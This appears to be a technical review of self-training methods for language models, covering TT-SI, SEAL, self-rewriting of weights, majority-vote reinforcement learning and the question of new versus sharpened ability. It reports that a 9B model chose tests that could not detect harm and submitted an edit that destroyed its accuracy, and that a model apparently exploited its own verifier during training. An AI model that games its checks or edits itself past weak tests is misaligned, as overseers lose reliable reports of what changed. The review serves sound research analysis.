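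It is also unclear how much selecting uncertain requests contributes. On SealTool, the method picked 190 of the 294 requests for training. Training on all 294 gave 73.5%, only a point higher than training on the 190, which supports skipping the other 104 to save computing time. However, training only on those 104, which the model was confident about, still gave 70.1%. By Acikgoz and colleagues' figures, they contained about 4% of the model's errors, or roughly four requests, yet training on them increased the number of correct answers by about ten. Variation between runs may explain some of this (the untrained model's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points), but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that the method works by repairing particular weaknesses.

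Acikgoz and colleagues also compare TT-SI with ordinary fine-tuning on SealTool's official training set of about 13,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.2%, and TT-SI did better with 68 times fewer examples. TT-SI doesn't necessarily use less computation, though, because it needs a separate training run for each of the 190 requests and discards the result each time. The ordinary fine-tuned model can keep answering requests without more training.

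A model with seven billion weights gained less, going from 81.0% to 84.0% on SealTool. Acikgoz and colleagues say the method can't supply knowledge the model lacks, such as a medical concept newer than its training data.

### Writing notes to learn from

In TT-SI, people write the instructions for generating examples, and the model gets no feedback on whether an example helped. SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), trains the model to write more useful examples. The paper uses the term "self-edit" for whatever the model writes to guide its own update, which may be training text, training settings or both.

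Their main experiment is about learning facts from a passage. At inference time the model reads the passage and lists its implications. If the passage says that a city's first bridge opened in 1932, the model might write that the city had no bridge in 1931. An optimiser then fine-tunes an adapter on the passage and the list, and the model has to answer questions without seeing the passage again. In symbols, if θ stands for the weights and SE for the self-edit, the updated weights are

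θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SFT is ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning.

Before any of this, the model learns to write good lists in an outer loop that needs questions with known answers. In each round, Zweiger and colleagues take 50 passages and have the model write five self-edits for each. They fine-tune three separate copies of the model on each self-edit, using different random seeds, and test the copies on questions about the passage. They then fine-tune the model on the best-scoring self-edit for each passage, so that it becomes more likely to write lists of that kind. One round takes 750 trial updates and about six hours on two high-end processors.

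This is the policy gradient described earlier for Cursor, in a simple form. If the reward *r* is 1 for a self-edit worth keeping and 0 for any other, the outer loop moves the weights in the direction of

(1/*NM*) Σ *rᵢⱼ* ∇ log *p*(SE*ᵢⱼ* | *Cᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of passages, *M* the number of self-edits per passage, *Cᵢ* a passage and *p* the probability that the model writes that self-edit. Every term with a zero reward disappears, and what remains is plain fine-tuning on the successful self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues first tried more elaborate algorithms, including the GRPO optimiser that TTRL uses, but found the training unstable. The reward also depends on the current weights, because a list that teaches one version of the model something may teach a later version nothing. Each round therefore needs new self-edits and new tests.

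Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In the first column of results, the model learns one passage at a time, always from the same starting weights. In the second, it learns all 200 passages in a single update.

| What the model trains on | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
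| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's list | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own list, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone does almost nothing, so restating the facts matters. The outer loop adds 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 for the combined update. It also makes a small model's notes as good as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

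That comparison depends heavily on the wording of the request for notes, as Zweiger and colleagues show in an appendix. Without the outer loop, asking for a "long list of implications" gave 49.3%, and asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. Both beat the headline 47.0%. GPT-4.1 wrote its list in response to the original, weaker prompt, so it might also do better with another one. The outer loop still improved results with all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points. The best result was 55.6%, from the rewriting prompt after two rounds. The outer loop seems to teach the model partly to write more, which can also be achieved by asking for it, and partly something else.

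The second experiment uses puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Here the self-edit is a set of choices from a menu rather than training text. The model chooses which kinds of altered grids to add to the training data (such as rotations and reflections), the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which tokens to train on. Existing programs then create the altered grids and run the training. In the outer loop, Llama-3.2-1B proposed 15 sets of settings for each of 11 puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues reinforced those that led to a correct answer.

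Zweiger and colleagues then had the model propose five sets of settings for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 proposals, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Without the outer loop, the success rate was 20%, and a model that saw the examples only in its context solved none of the puzzles. These percentages are weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole, because they had selected puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings. Settings chosen by people for an earlier paper solved all eight. The model learned to come close to a configuration that researchers already knew. Since that configuration works for every puzzle in the set, the model didn't need to adapt its choice to the puzzle.

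Once the outer loop has finished, SEAL can update on a passage without an answer key, but it can't check whether the update worked. The outer loop itself can't train on text that comes without questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would remove the need for an answer key, but a model that misread the passage could write a question and answer with the same mistake, then reward itself for learning it.

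### Changing the weights without training

In both TT-SI and SEAL, the model supplies the text or the settings, and an optimiser uses gradients to change the weights. In a method that the Rio Times reported on in November 2026, the model writes the code that changes the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-rewriting. It takes up an idea from a blog post earlier that month, in which a frontier model edited a much smaller model that kept getting stuck in loops.

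The model is Qwen3.5-27B, which reasons at length before it gives a final answer. A session in the version of the method that gave the largest gains goes as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems in competition mathematics. Software grades the answers against a key and reports how many were right, how many ran out of tokens before reaching an answer and how often the finished ones were correct.
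2. The model then works in turns. It can run Python code that reads and replaces weights, run the network on practice problems with and without its edit, or inspect hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.
3. It may run the network 20 times and code 200 times, within three hours. The software refuses any code that computes gradients or uses an optimiser.
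4. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests it on 256 practice problems that the session could not use. The model sees the result and either submits the edit or withdraws it.

The model does all its reasoning with its original weights, and only the test runs use the edited ones. A harmful edit therefore can't damage the process meant to detect it.

One helper function supplied with the session shows what an edit can look like. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with

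*W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*,

where *u* is a direction in the hidden state, scaled to length one, and α is a fraction. The new matrix writes the same output as before, except that the part pointing along *u* is smaller. If a layer's output is (3, 4), *u* is (1, 0) and α is 0.05, the output becomes (2.85, 4). In an early session the model compared its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. It took the difference as *u* and removed 5% of it at layer 8. On problems that it hadn't seen, this raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%, a real but tiny improvement.

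To judge an edit, the model uses a paired test. The original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem *i* with *n* answers from each version, the test computes

*dᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σ (*g¹ᵢⱼ* − *g⁰ᵢⱼ*),

where *g¹ᵢⱼ* is 1 if the edited version's answer *j* is correct and 0 if not, and *g⁰ᵢⱼ* is the same for the original. If the edited version gets three out of four answers right and the original gets one, *dᵢ* is 0.5. The average of *dᵢ* over all problems is the estimated gain, and the spread of the values shows how uncertain it is. Pairing removes the noise that would arise if one version happened to get easier problems. It doesn't make single answers comparable, because the same model can produce different text even with the same seed.

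Fan and colleagues report all of the first eight sessions run under these rules. They evaluated every submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model scored 57.2%.

| Session | What the model did | Gain on the reserved practice problems (points) | Accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted a change to 7 layers | 2.5 | 57.8 |
| 2 | Submitted a change to layer 63 | 6.6 | 61.3 |
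| 3, 4 | Kept no edit | – | – |
| 5, 6 | Withdrew an edit after the final test | 0.2 each | – |
| 7 | Kept no edit | – | – |
| 8 | Submitted one change to all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 63.8 |

Session 8 produced the headline gain of 6.6 points. The model added 0.5 to a setting in its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's own explanation, this makes old contents of the summary fade faster. The 95% interval for the gain is 5.0 to 8.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even though this was the best of eight attempts.

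### What the 6.6 points consist of

Fan and colleagues' eight sessions are separate attempts, because each starts from the original weights and each submitted edit replaces the previous one. The paper presents them as a rising curve in which "the model in use" only ever gets better. But the sessions differ only in their random seed, so the three submitted edits could have come in any order, and five of the six possible orders would have included a fall. Two of the eight attempts clearly worked, one made little difference and five produced nothing. This is useful evidence that the model can improve itself once, but not that improvements accumulate.

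The method dropped five of its eight attempts, which is safer than keeping them all. The final test was less good at ranking the edits that remained. It gave sessions 1 and 8 the same score, 2.5 points, but their gains on new problems were 0.5 and 6.6. This may be partly because the test allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while the evaluation allowed 16,384.

That limit on tokens matters a great deal, because an answer that reaches it before the reasoning ends counts as wrong. Dividing overall accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives a rough accuracy for the finished ones:

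| Version | Answers that finished (%) | Correct among those (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 86.1 | 57.2 |
| Session 2 | 71.2 | 86.1 | 61.3 |
| Session 8 | 73.9 | 86.3 | 63.8 |

The middle column hardly changes, so nearly all of the gain matches the increase in finished answers. The edited model finishes in time more often, and when it does, it is right about as often as before. This is useful, especially since the additional answers probably include some of the harder problems, but it is a different kind of improvement from doing better mathematics.

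The gain may also depend on the token limit. About a third of the original model's answers ran out of tokens, but only 5.6% of all its answers repeated the same text until the end. The others that ran out were just long. Some of them would presumably have finished under a higher limit without the edit, which would shrink the gain. An edit that gets the same answers with fewer tokens would still save money.

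The model also had more help than the phrase "by its own reasoning" suggests. It had the answer key to thousands of practice problems. It was instructed to study its wrong and unfinished answers, find the components responsible, test changes of several strengths and keep an edit only if it helped on other problems. It was also given helper functions, including functions for finding the average difference between two groups of hidden states and for removing a direction from a matrix, which is most of what the layer-8 edit required. The model relied less on these functions for the edit from session 8, which it chose on its own.

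### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues claim that self-rewriting "emerges with scale". They gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family, with two, four and nine billion weights. All three had the same visible problem, a large share of answers that ran out of tokens.

The 2B model made no edit. Nine out of ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model compared its original and edited versions in 17 paired tests. The original solved 40% to 50% of the problems in every test and the edited version solved none, but the model kept adding changes until it had altered 240 weight tensors (the named blocks that hold a model's weights). It withdrew all the changes at the end. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its last layers and tested the result on a few problems that it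 already got wrong, so the tests couldn't detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

Those are bad failures, and they show that a test gives little protection when the model chooses it and can ignore the result. The evidence for a size threshold is weaker. Each of the smaller models had one complete session on its own weights. The 27B model also withdrew its edit under the same token limit, so none of the four models improved itself under equal conditions. The 27B model succeeded only after Fan and colleagues lowered the limit during sessions, which made its tests faster and allowed more of them. The smaller models were not given the lower limit or the final test on reserved problems.

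A second task gives a fairer comparison. Fan and colleagues made a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted. The 27B model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model reduced the extreme values in the damaged matrix to a fixed bound, but it also wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and trimmed 19 healthy matrices in the same way. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the damaged matrix, the copy reached 55.0%.

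None of the smaller models recovered any accuracy. The 9B model's code printed a measure of spread for each matrix, and the model overlooked that the value for the damaged one was about eight times as large as any other. As Fan and colleagues argue, the models here seem to differ more in how they use evidence than in their access to it. However, each size was again tested in only one session, and damage this extreme is much easier to recognise than an ordinary weakness in a working model. All of these results also come from one team and one family of models.

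### How much comes from outside

Ranked by how much outside information enters the loop, TT-SI comes lowest, SEAL comes next and self-rewriting comes highest.

| Method | Outside information before use | Outside information at each update | Check on whether the update helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT-SI | A prompt for writing examples | The user's request and the required format of a tool call | None |
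| SEAL | Questions and answers about 50 passages in each round | A new passage | None at inference time |
| Self-rewriting | Instructions and helper functions | Graded answers and an answer key for practice problems | Paired tests, then a test on reserved problems |

The order of the last two depends partly on what counts as information. SEAL takes in the most new knowledge, since every passage contains facts the model may not have had. Self-rewriting takes in the most information about correctness, because it uses the answer key at the start of a session, in every paired test and in the final test, whereas SEAL uses its answer key only in the outer loop.

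The method that gives the model the most direct control over its weights is therefore also the one that relies most on external marking. The 27B model needed the answer key to tell which of its edits to itself helped, because most of them made it worse or made no difference. TT-SI can do without an answer key partly because its updates are small and last for a single answer. If its updated weights carried over between requests, a wrong example would affect later answers too, and nothing in the loop would detect the mistake.

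## Whether the gain is new ability or better use of old ability

Self-training can raise a model's score in two ways. The model may answer correctly more often on problems it could already solve on some attempts, or it may begin to solve problems it could not solve before. Pass@1, the average accuracy of single answers, rises in both cases. The difference matters most for a system that trains itself over many rounds, because the gains from better use of old ability stop once the model reliably gives the best answers it can already produce, whereas new ability could lead to further gains.

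### Success within many attempts

The usual way to separate the two is to give the model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@256 unchanged, it has probably shifted probability towards answers the model could already find. If the trained model solves problems on which 256 attempts used to fail, it has probably gained a new ability.

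In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based on the true answers. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, an untrained model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. As training continued, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but that the models lost some of the rarer ones.

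When *k* is large, however, a model can succeed by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer within 1,024 attempts. A trained model gives less varied answers, so its lower pass@k may partly reflect fewer different guesses. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were five of six and four of six, which is too few problems to settle much. The objection applies less to their programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

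Pass@k with a large k can also credit a model with an ability that many users wouldn't say it has. A model that finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts is no help to someone who can't tell which attempt was right. Raising the success rate to one in two would feel like a new ability to that person, but pass@10,000 would hardly change because it was already close to 100%.

Neither the TTRL paper nor its main follow-up reports a pass@k curve for a model before and after TTRL, so Yue and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about training on a majority vote. Still, it would be surprising if majority-vote rewards, which are less accurate, widened the range of problems a model can solve when rewards based on true answers had narrowed it.

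### Why a majority reward sharpens

That follow-up is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on TTRL. They argue mathematically that training on a majority vote leads to sharpening, a shift of probability towards answers the model already favours.

Their argument starts from a standard training objective: earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a number β, so a larger β means smaller changes. For a single problem, let *p* be the probability that the reference model gives the majority answer, and *q* the probability after the update. A rollout with the majority answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, so the average reward is simply *q*. The best update maximises

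*q* − β[*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))].

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = e^(1/β) · *p*/(1 − *p*).

At the optimum, the odds of the majority answer are e^(1/β) times their original value. The probabilities of all rollouts that give the majority answer rise by one factor, and those of all other rollouts fall by another, because any other way of redistributing probability would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

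With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A majority answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.67. One step raises the odds to 1.81, a probability of 64%. If each new version serves as the reference for the next step, the next three steps raise the probability to 83%, 93% and 97%.

Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the majority answer is right. Take two problems, each with a majority answer at 40%. On problem A that answer is correct. On problem B it is wrong, and the correct answer has 5%. Four full steps have the following effect:

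| | Before | After four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on A, one attempt | 40% | 97% |
| Correct on B, one attempt | 5% | 0.2% |
| Average pass@1 | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| Average pass@100 | 99.7% | 60% |

The average score more than doubles, but the model almost stops finding an answer that it used to find about once in 20 attempts. This is a more extreme form of the pattern that Yue and colleagues observed.

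The worked numbers depend on updating the reference along with the model. If the penalty always compared the model with its original version, the best probability would be 64% at every step and the process would stop there. In practice, training often omits the penalty. He et al. used none by default, and when they tested one they set β to 0.005, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e²⁰⁰. The formula is best read as describing the direction of training, since the speed in real runs depends on other settings such as the learning rate.

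He et al. give a proof sketch that extends the argument to other intrinsic rewards, including several that increase with the model's confidence in its own text. The sketch covers rewards that rise with the probability of the answer, but self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, needs a separate analysis.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

He and colleagues use the single-step result to derive a theorem about repeated training. Under the theorem, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1, and the combined probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) at each step. In the main text, they assume that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that its probability rises at every step.

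The second assumption is too weak to prove the result. A probability that goes from 40% to 50%, then 55%, 57.5% and so on rises at every step but never passes 60%. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, which requires every update to close at least some fixed fraction of the gap between the current probability and the optimum for that step. One per cent would be enough, provided that every update closes at least that much of the gap.

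The fraction does affect the speed. If η is the fraction closed at each step, the remaining doubt eventually shrinks by a factor of about

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)).

With β = 1 and full steps, 37% of the doubt remains after each step. If each step closes a tenth of the gap, about 94% remains. The rate stated in the theorem therefore holds only when every step reaches its optimum. (One inequality in the proof also points the wrong way. The conclusion survives, because the majority's probability only grows, which makes the first step the slowest in relative terms.)

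Real training doesn't guarantee a fixed fraction. If the majority answer has a 99% probability and the model writes eight rollouts, all eight agree 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Still, the predicted behaviour appeared in a direct test, in which He et al. trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers started at 7% to 15% and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps, and none of them lost its lead.

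This supports the theorem, but under unusually favourable conditions. A vote over 1,024 answers has little sampling noise, and with only one problem in training, learning from other problems cannot affect the result. Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their own analysis of majority votes, which treats each update separately and does not assume that the model's preferred answer stays the same from one update to the next.

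### How a model can beat its own vote

Zuo and colleagues report that, after TTRL on AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points above the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote over 16 answers. If the majority answer to each problem had stayed the same throughout training, and the model had learned to give that answer every time, its average accuracy would only have equalled the accuracy of its first vote.

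He and colleagues later measured a smaller excess, using votes of up to 1,024 answers:

| Model | Untrained, vote of 1,024 (%) | After TTRL, single answers (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3 | 48.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.1 | 17.3 |

They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the scores after training are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake. A different sampling setting might explain why the excess is smaller than 20 points, but the size of the vote doesn't, since a vote of 16 scored 38.1% for the smaller model. Even so, an excess of 11.6 points on AMC's 83 problems is equivalent to about ten more problems solved, which the theorem doesn't allow.

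The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes that majority answers stay fixed, whereas in ordinary TTRL they change. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of problems whose majority answer changed from one training step to the next. For Llama-3.2-3B on AMC, this share rose sharply early in training and then fell as the votes settled.

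The excess over a vote of 1,024 is more likely to arise because training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. Chance can flip a close vote, but it doesn't explain this excess. He et al. found some evidence of such changes in experiments with a different intrinsic reward, based on the model's confidence in its own text. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model's initial answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. They then trained the model separately on each of six other problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. Each time, the model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on changed from wrong to right.

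The model had already gone from wrong to right on these two problems when it trained on them. They were unusually easy to correct, because most of the model's confident attempts at them were already right. The experiment shows that training on some problems can affect others, but it gives little evidence of how often this helps.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the model was learning mathematics from its labels. He and colleagues trained the model only on 32 problems for which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After the first 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. The gain can't have come from the content of those answers. It seems more likely that the model changed how it writes its answers, for example by finishing sooner or committing to one result.

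Beating the first vote is therefore weaker evidence of new ability than it appears. He and colleagues take it to mean that TTRL lets the model "solve a broader range of problems", but a vote picks only the most common answer. If 15% of the rollouts gave the right answer and 20% gave the leading wrong one, a small change elsewhere could reverse the order, and TTRL would then reinforce the right answer. The model would beat its first vote with an answer it had already been giving 15% of the time.

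Lin and colleagues' tracking results fit this interpretation. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were solvable both before and after training. Only 0.7% went from no success to success, and performance worsened on 21.6%. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but only two of the 500 problems (0.4%) counted as newly learned.

They put 53.8% of MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-3B in the "degraded" category, which they describe as problems "corrupted from correct to incorrect". If the model could no longer solve any of these, its final accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%, but it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The model must still have been able to solve many of the degraded problems, though less reliably.

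### Shorter answers

Zuo and colleagues also recorded the average length of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers in the runs described earlier on separate difficulty levels of MATH-500, and these lengths are a strong clue to what changed.

| Level | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Answer length, before → after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2 | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | 2,125 → 614 |
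| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2 | 1,751 → 985 |

Before training, the model did worse on level 1 than on level 3 and wrote its longest answers to the easiest problems. A lack of mathematical knowledge doesn't explain this. The software cut off any answer that reached 3,072 tokens, and the level 1 answers averaged 2,339, so a large share of them probably reached the limit. If the answers that finished were about as long as those after training, roughly 70% were cut off. Some of these may have given the right result and then repeated themselves, so the share that lost marks is unknown.

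After training, the answers were about a quarter as long, and the odd ordering had mostly disappeared. Much of the gain at level 1 therefore seems to come from the model learning to answer and stop. This resembles the weight edit described earlier, which raised a model's accuracy mainly by helping it finish more answers within the limit. At level 5, the answers also shrank by 44%, and accuracy rose much less.

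Standard training could also have produced most of TTRL's gain. Taking the most probable token at each step, the raw model scored 33.0% on MATH-500 before TTRL and 80.0% after it. The publisher's instruction-trained version scored 74.2%. Measuring from the raw model therefore makes TTRL's gain look larger than measuring from that version would. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that raw Qwen models lose a lot of accuracy when researchers wrap the question in the official chat format. An unsuitable prompt can therefore lower a model's starting score, and recovering that loss can look like an improvement in ability.

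This doesn't explain every gain. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and Zuo and colleagues allowed it more than 32,000 tokens per answer, yet TTRL raised its AIME 2024 score from 51.7% to 69.2%. Learning to stop in time is a less likely explanation here, but sharpening is a good one. When a model is right on half its attempts, its most common answer will often be correct.

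### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reward errors, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 29.1. Almost three quarters of the improvement therefore needed no information about correctness.

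This is surprising because a random reward should cancel out. If the reward is independent of the answer, each answer is as likely to gain probability as to lose it, and the average update is zero. Researchers have offered several explanations for why the cancellation fails:

- **Clipping.** Many training algorithms limit how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to about 20% in relative terms. A token at 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while one at 85% can rise all the way to 100%. This could favour habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the form of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, the spread of the model's predictions.
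- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems in its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Some researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and find gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. On their account, a strong enough model improves under almost any training.

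*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A later paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), uses random-reward training to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included the instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers propose that the prompt brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to strengthen it.

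All of these explanations attribute the gain to something already in the model before training. They also weaken the evidence for TTRL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model gained 36.7 points on MATH-500 with TTRL, but the random-reward result suggests that a large part of this gain might have appeared whatever answers the vote had chosen. The size of that part can't be found by subtracting the random-reward gain from the TTRL gain, because the two come from different set-ups.

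Random rewards can't explain all of TTRL's results, however. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and found that random rewards, and rewards for incorrect majority answers, did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse, but the same model gained 15 points on MATH-500 with TTRL. Memorised test problems can't explain everything either. Qwen2.5-7B came out before the 2025 AIME competition, and in Lin and colleagues' runs TTRL raised its score on those problems from 6.4% to 15.6%, or about three more problems out of 30. In these cases the vote seems to have supplied useful information about which of the model's own answers to prefer.

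### When checking is easier than solving

The best argument that the gain is new ability is that some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the integral of a complicated function can take ingenuity, but checking a proposed answer takes a few numerical evaluations. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a proof checker can confirm in seconds. Some researchers call this the asymmetry between generation and verification, and argue that rewards based on it can improve a model more than rewards based on the model's own confidence.

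A checker adds information that a vote lacks. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem in 1% of its rollouts. A majority vote will almost certainly reward a different answer. With 64 rollouts, there is a 47% chance that at least one is right. If exactly one is, a reliable checker gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then gives the correct rollout an advantage of about +7.9, whereas under the vote its advantage would be negative.

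By the standard of pass@k, this is still better use of old ability, since the model could already produce the answer. It might lead to new ability if practising a method that used to succeed 1% of the time lets the model solve other problems it had never solved. Whether this happens is an open question, and Yue and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it. Their models trained with true answers, which are as informative as any checker, and still solved fewer problems at large *k* than the base models. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems solved, but the new reasoning came from that stronger model.

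*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason for the failure. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful rollouts, so even with a perfect checker it has nothing to strengthen when every rollout fails, as happens on the problems that require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this and extend the range of problems a model can solve. If so, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found would be a result of how the models were trained, not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

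He and colleagues ran their own test of checking on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 27, one solution is (2 + 7) × 3. Four numbers can form 7,680 expressions by varying their order, the operations and the brackets, but checking one expression takes three calculations. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. In the condition they call self-verification, the model wrote an expression and then, given a separate prompt, judged whether the expression was valid and reached the target.

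The paper is ambiguous about the source of the reward, which matters a great deal, but it was most likely the model's own verdict. He and colleagues call that verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and report that reward accuracy fell at around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting the verifier. A reward from an exact program would have had no errors to exploit. However, they also write that the "ground truth scoring function", an ordinary program, determined whether expressions were correct. Taken literally, that would make the experiment another case of training with true answers, but the program was probably used to measure accuracy and to train a separate comparison model.

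On that reading, self-verification did better than a reward based on the model's confidence for both model sizes. Reward accuracy recovered after the dip and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% and finished above 80%. It worked with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried. The base version succeeded only with the more detailed prompt, which instructs the model to work through the checks in order and not look for its own solution.

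He and colleagues present this as evidence for external rewards, but the model's own verdict is an intrinsic reward as defined here. The experiment suggests that a model can turn an ability to check into an ability to solve, if it checks well enough to begin with. That allows more improvement than a vote does, because the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one. Improvement is then limited by what the model can check, and a mistake it makes consistently when checking would go uncorrected.

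Countdown is also a poor test of new ability. It has so few possible expressions that even an untrained model that guessed widely would solve most puzzles given enough attempts, and He and colleagues give no pass@k results for the task. Their comparison also leaves out majority voting, the method TTRL uses, so it doesn't show how much better self-verification is than voting.

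## Which new tasks the improvement reaches

Even if self-training only makes better use of what a model can already do, the gain is worth more if it extends beyond the problems in the update. Researchers call such problems "out-of-distribution", but they use the term differently. He and colleagues apply it to two further problems from the benchmark they were training on, while Zuo and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. The results are easier to compare when sorted by how much the test problems differ from the training problems.

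### A scale of distance

| Distance | Example, for a model that practised on AIME 2024 | What could produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Problem 7 of AIME 2024 again | A stronger preference for one answer |
| Same set | An AIME 2024 problem left out of the practice | Methods that several problems share |
| Same subject | MATH-500 | Mathematical methods, or habits of writing that suit any mathematics problem |
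| New subject | A chemistry exam | General habits of reasoning, or a shared answer format |
| New kind of task | Booking a flight with software tools | Something that nearly all of the model's work depends on |

TTRL's headline scores belong in the first row, because the model was trained on the same questions used to test it. The training didn't include the correct answers, so the model can't have memorised them from it. But the gain may not extend to other questions. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and before training a single answer from the model is right 40% of the time, while its most common answer is right for 60 of the questions. Training could simply teach the model to give that most common answer to each question. Its score would then rise from 40% to 60% on this exam but stay at 40% on new questions.

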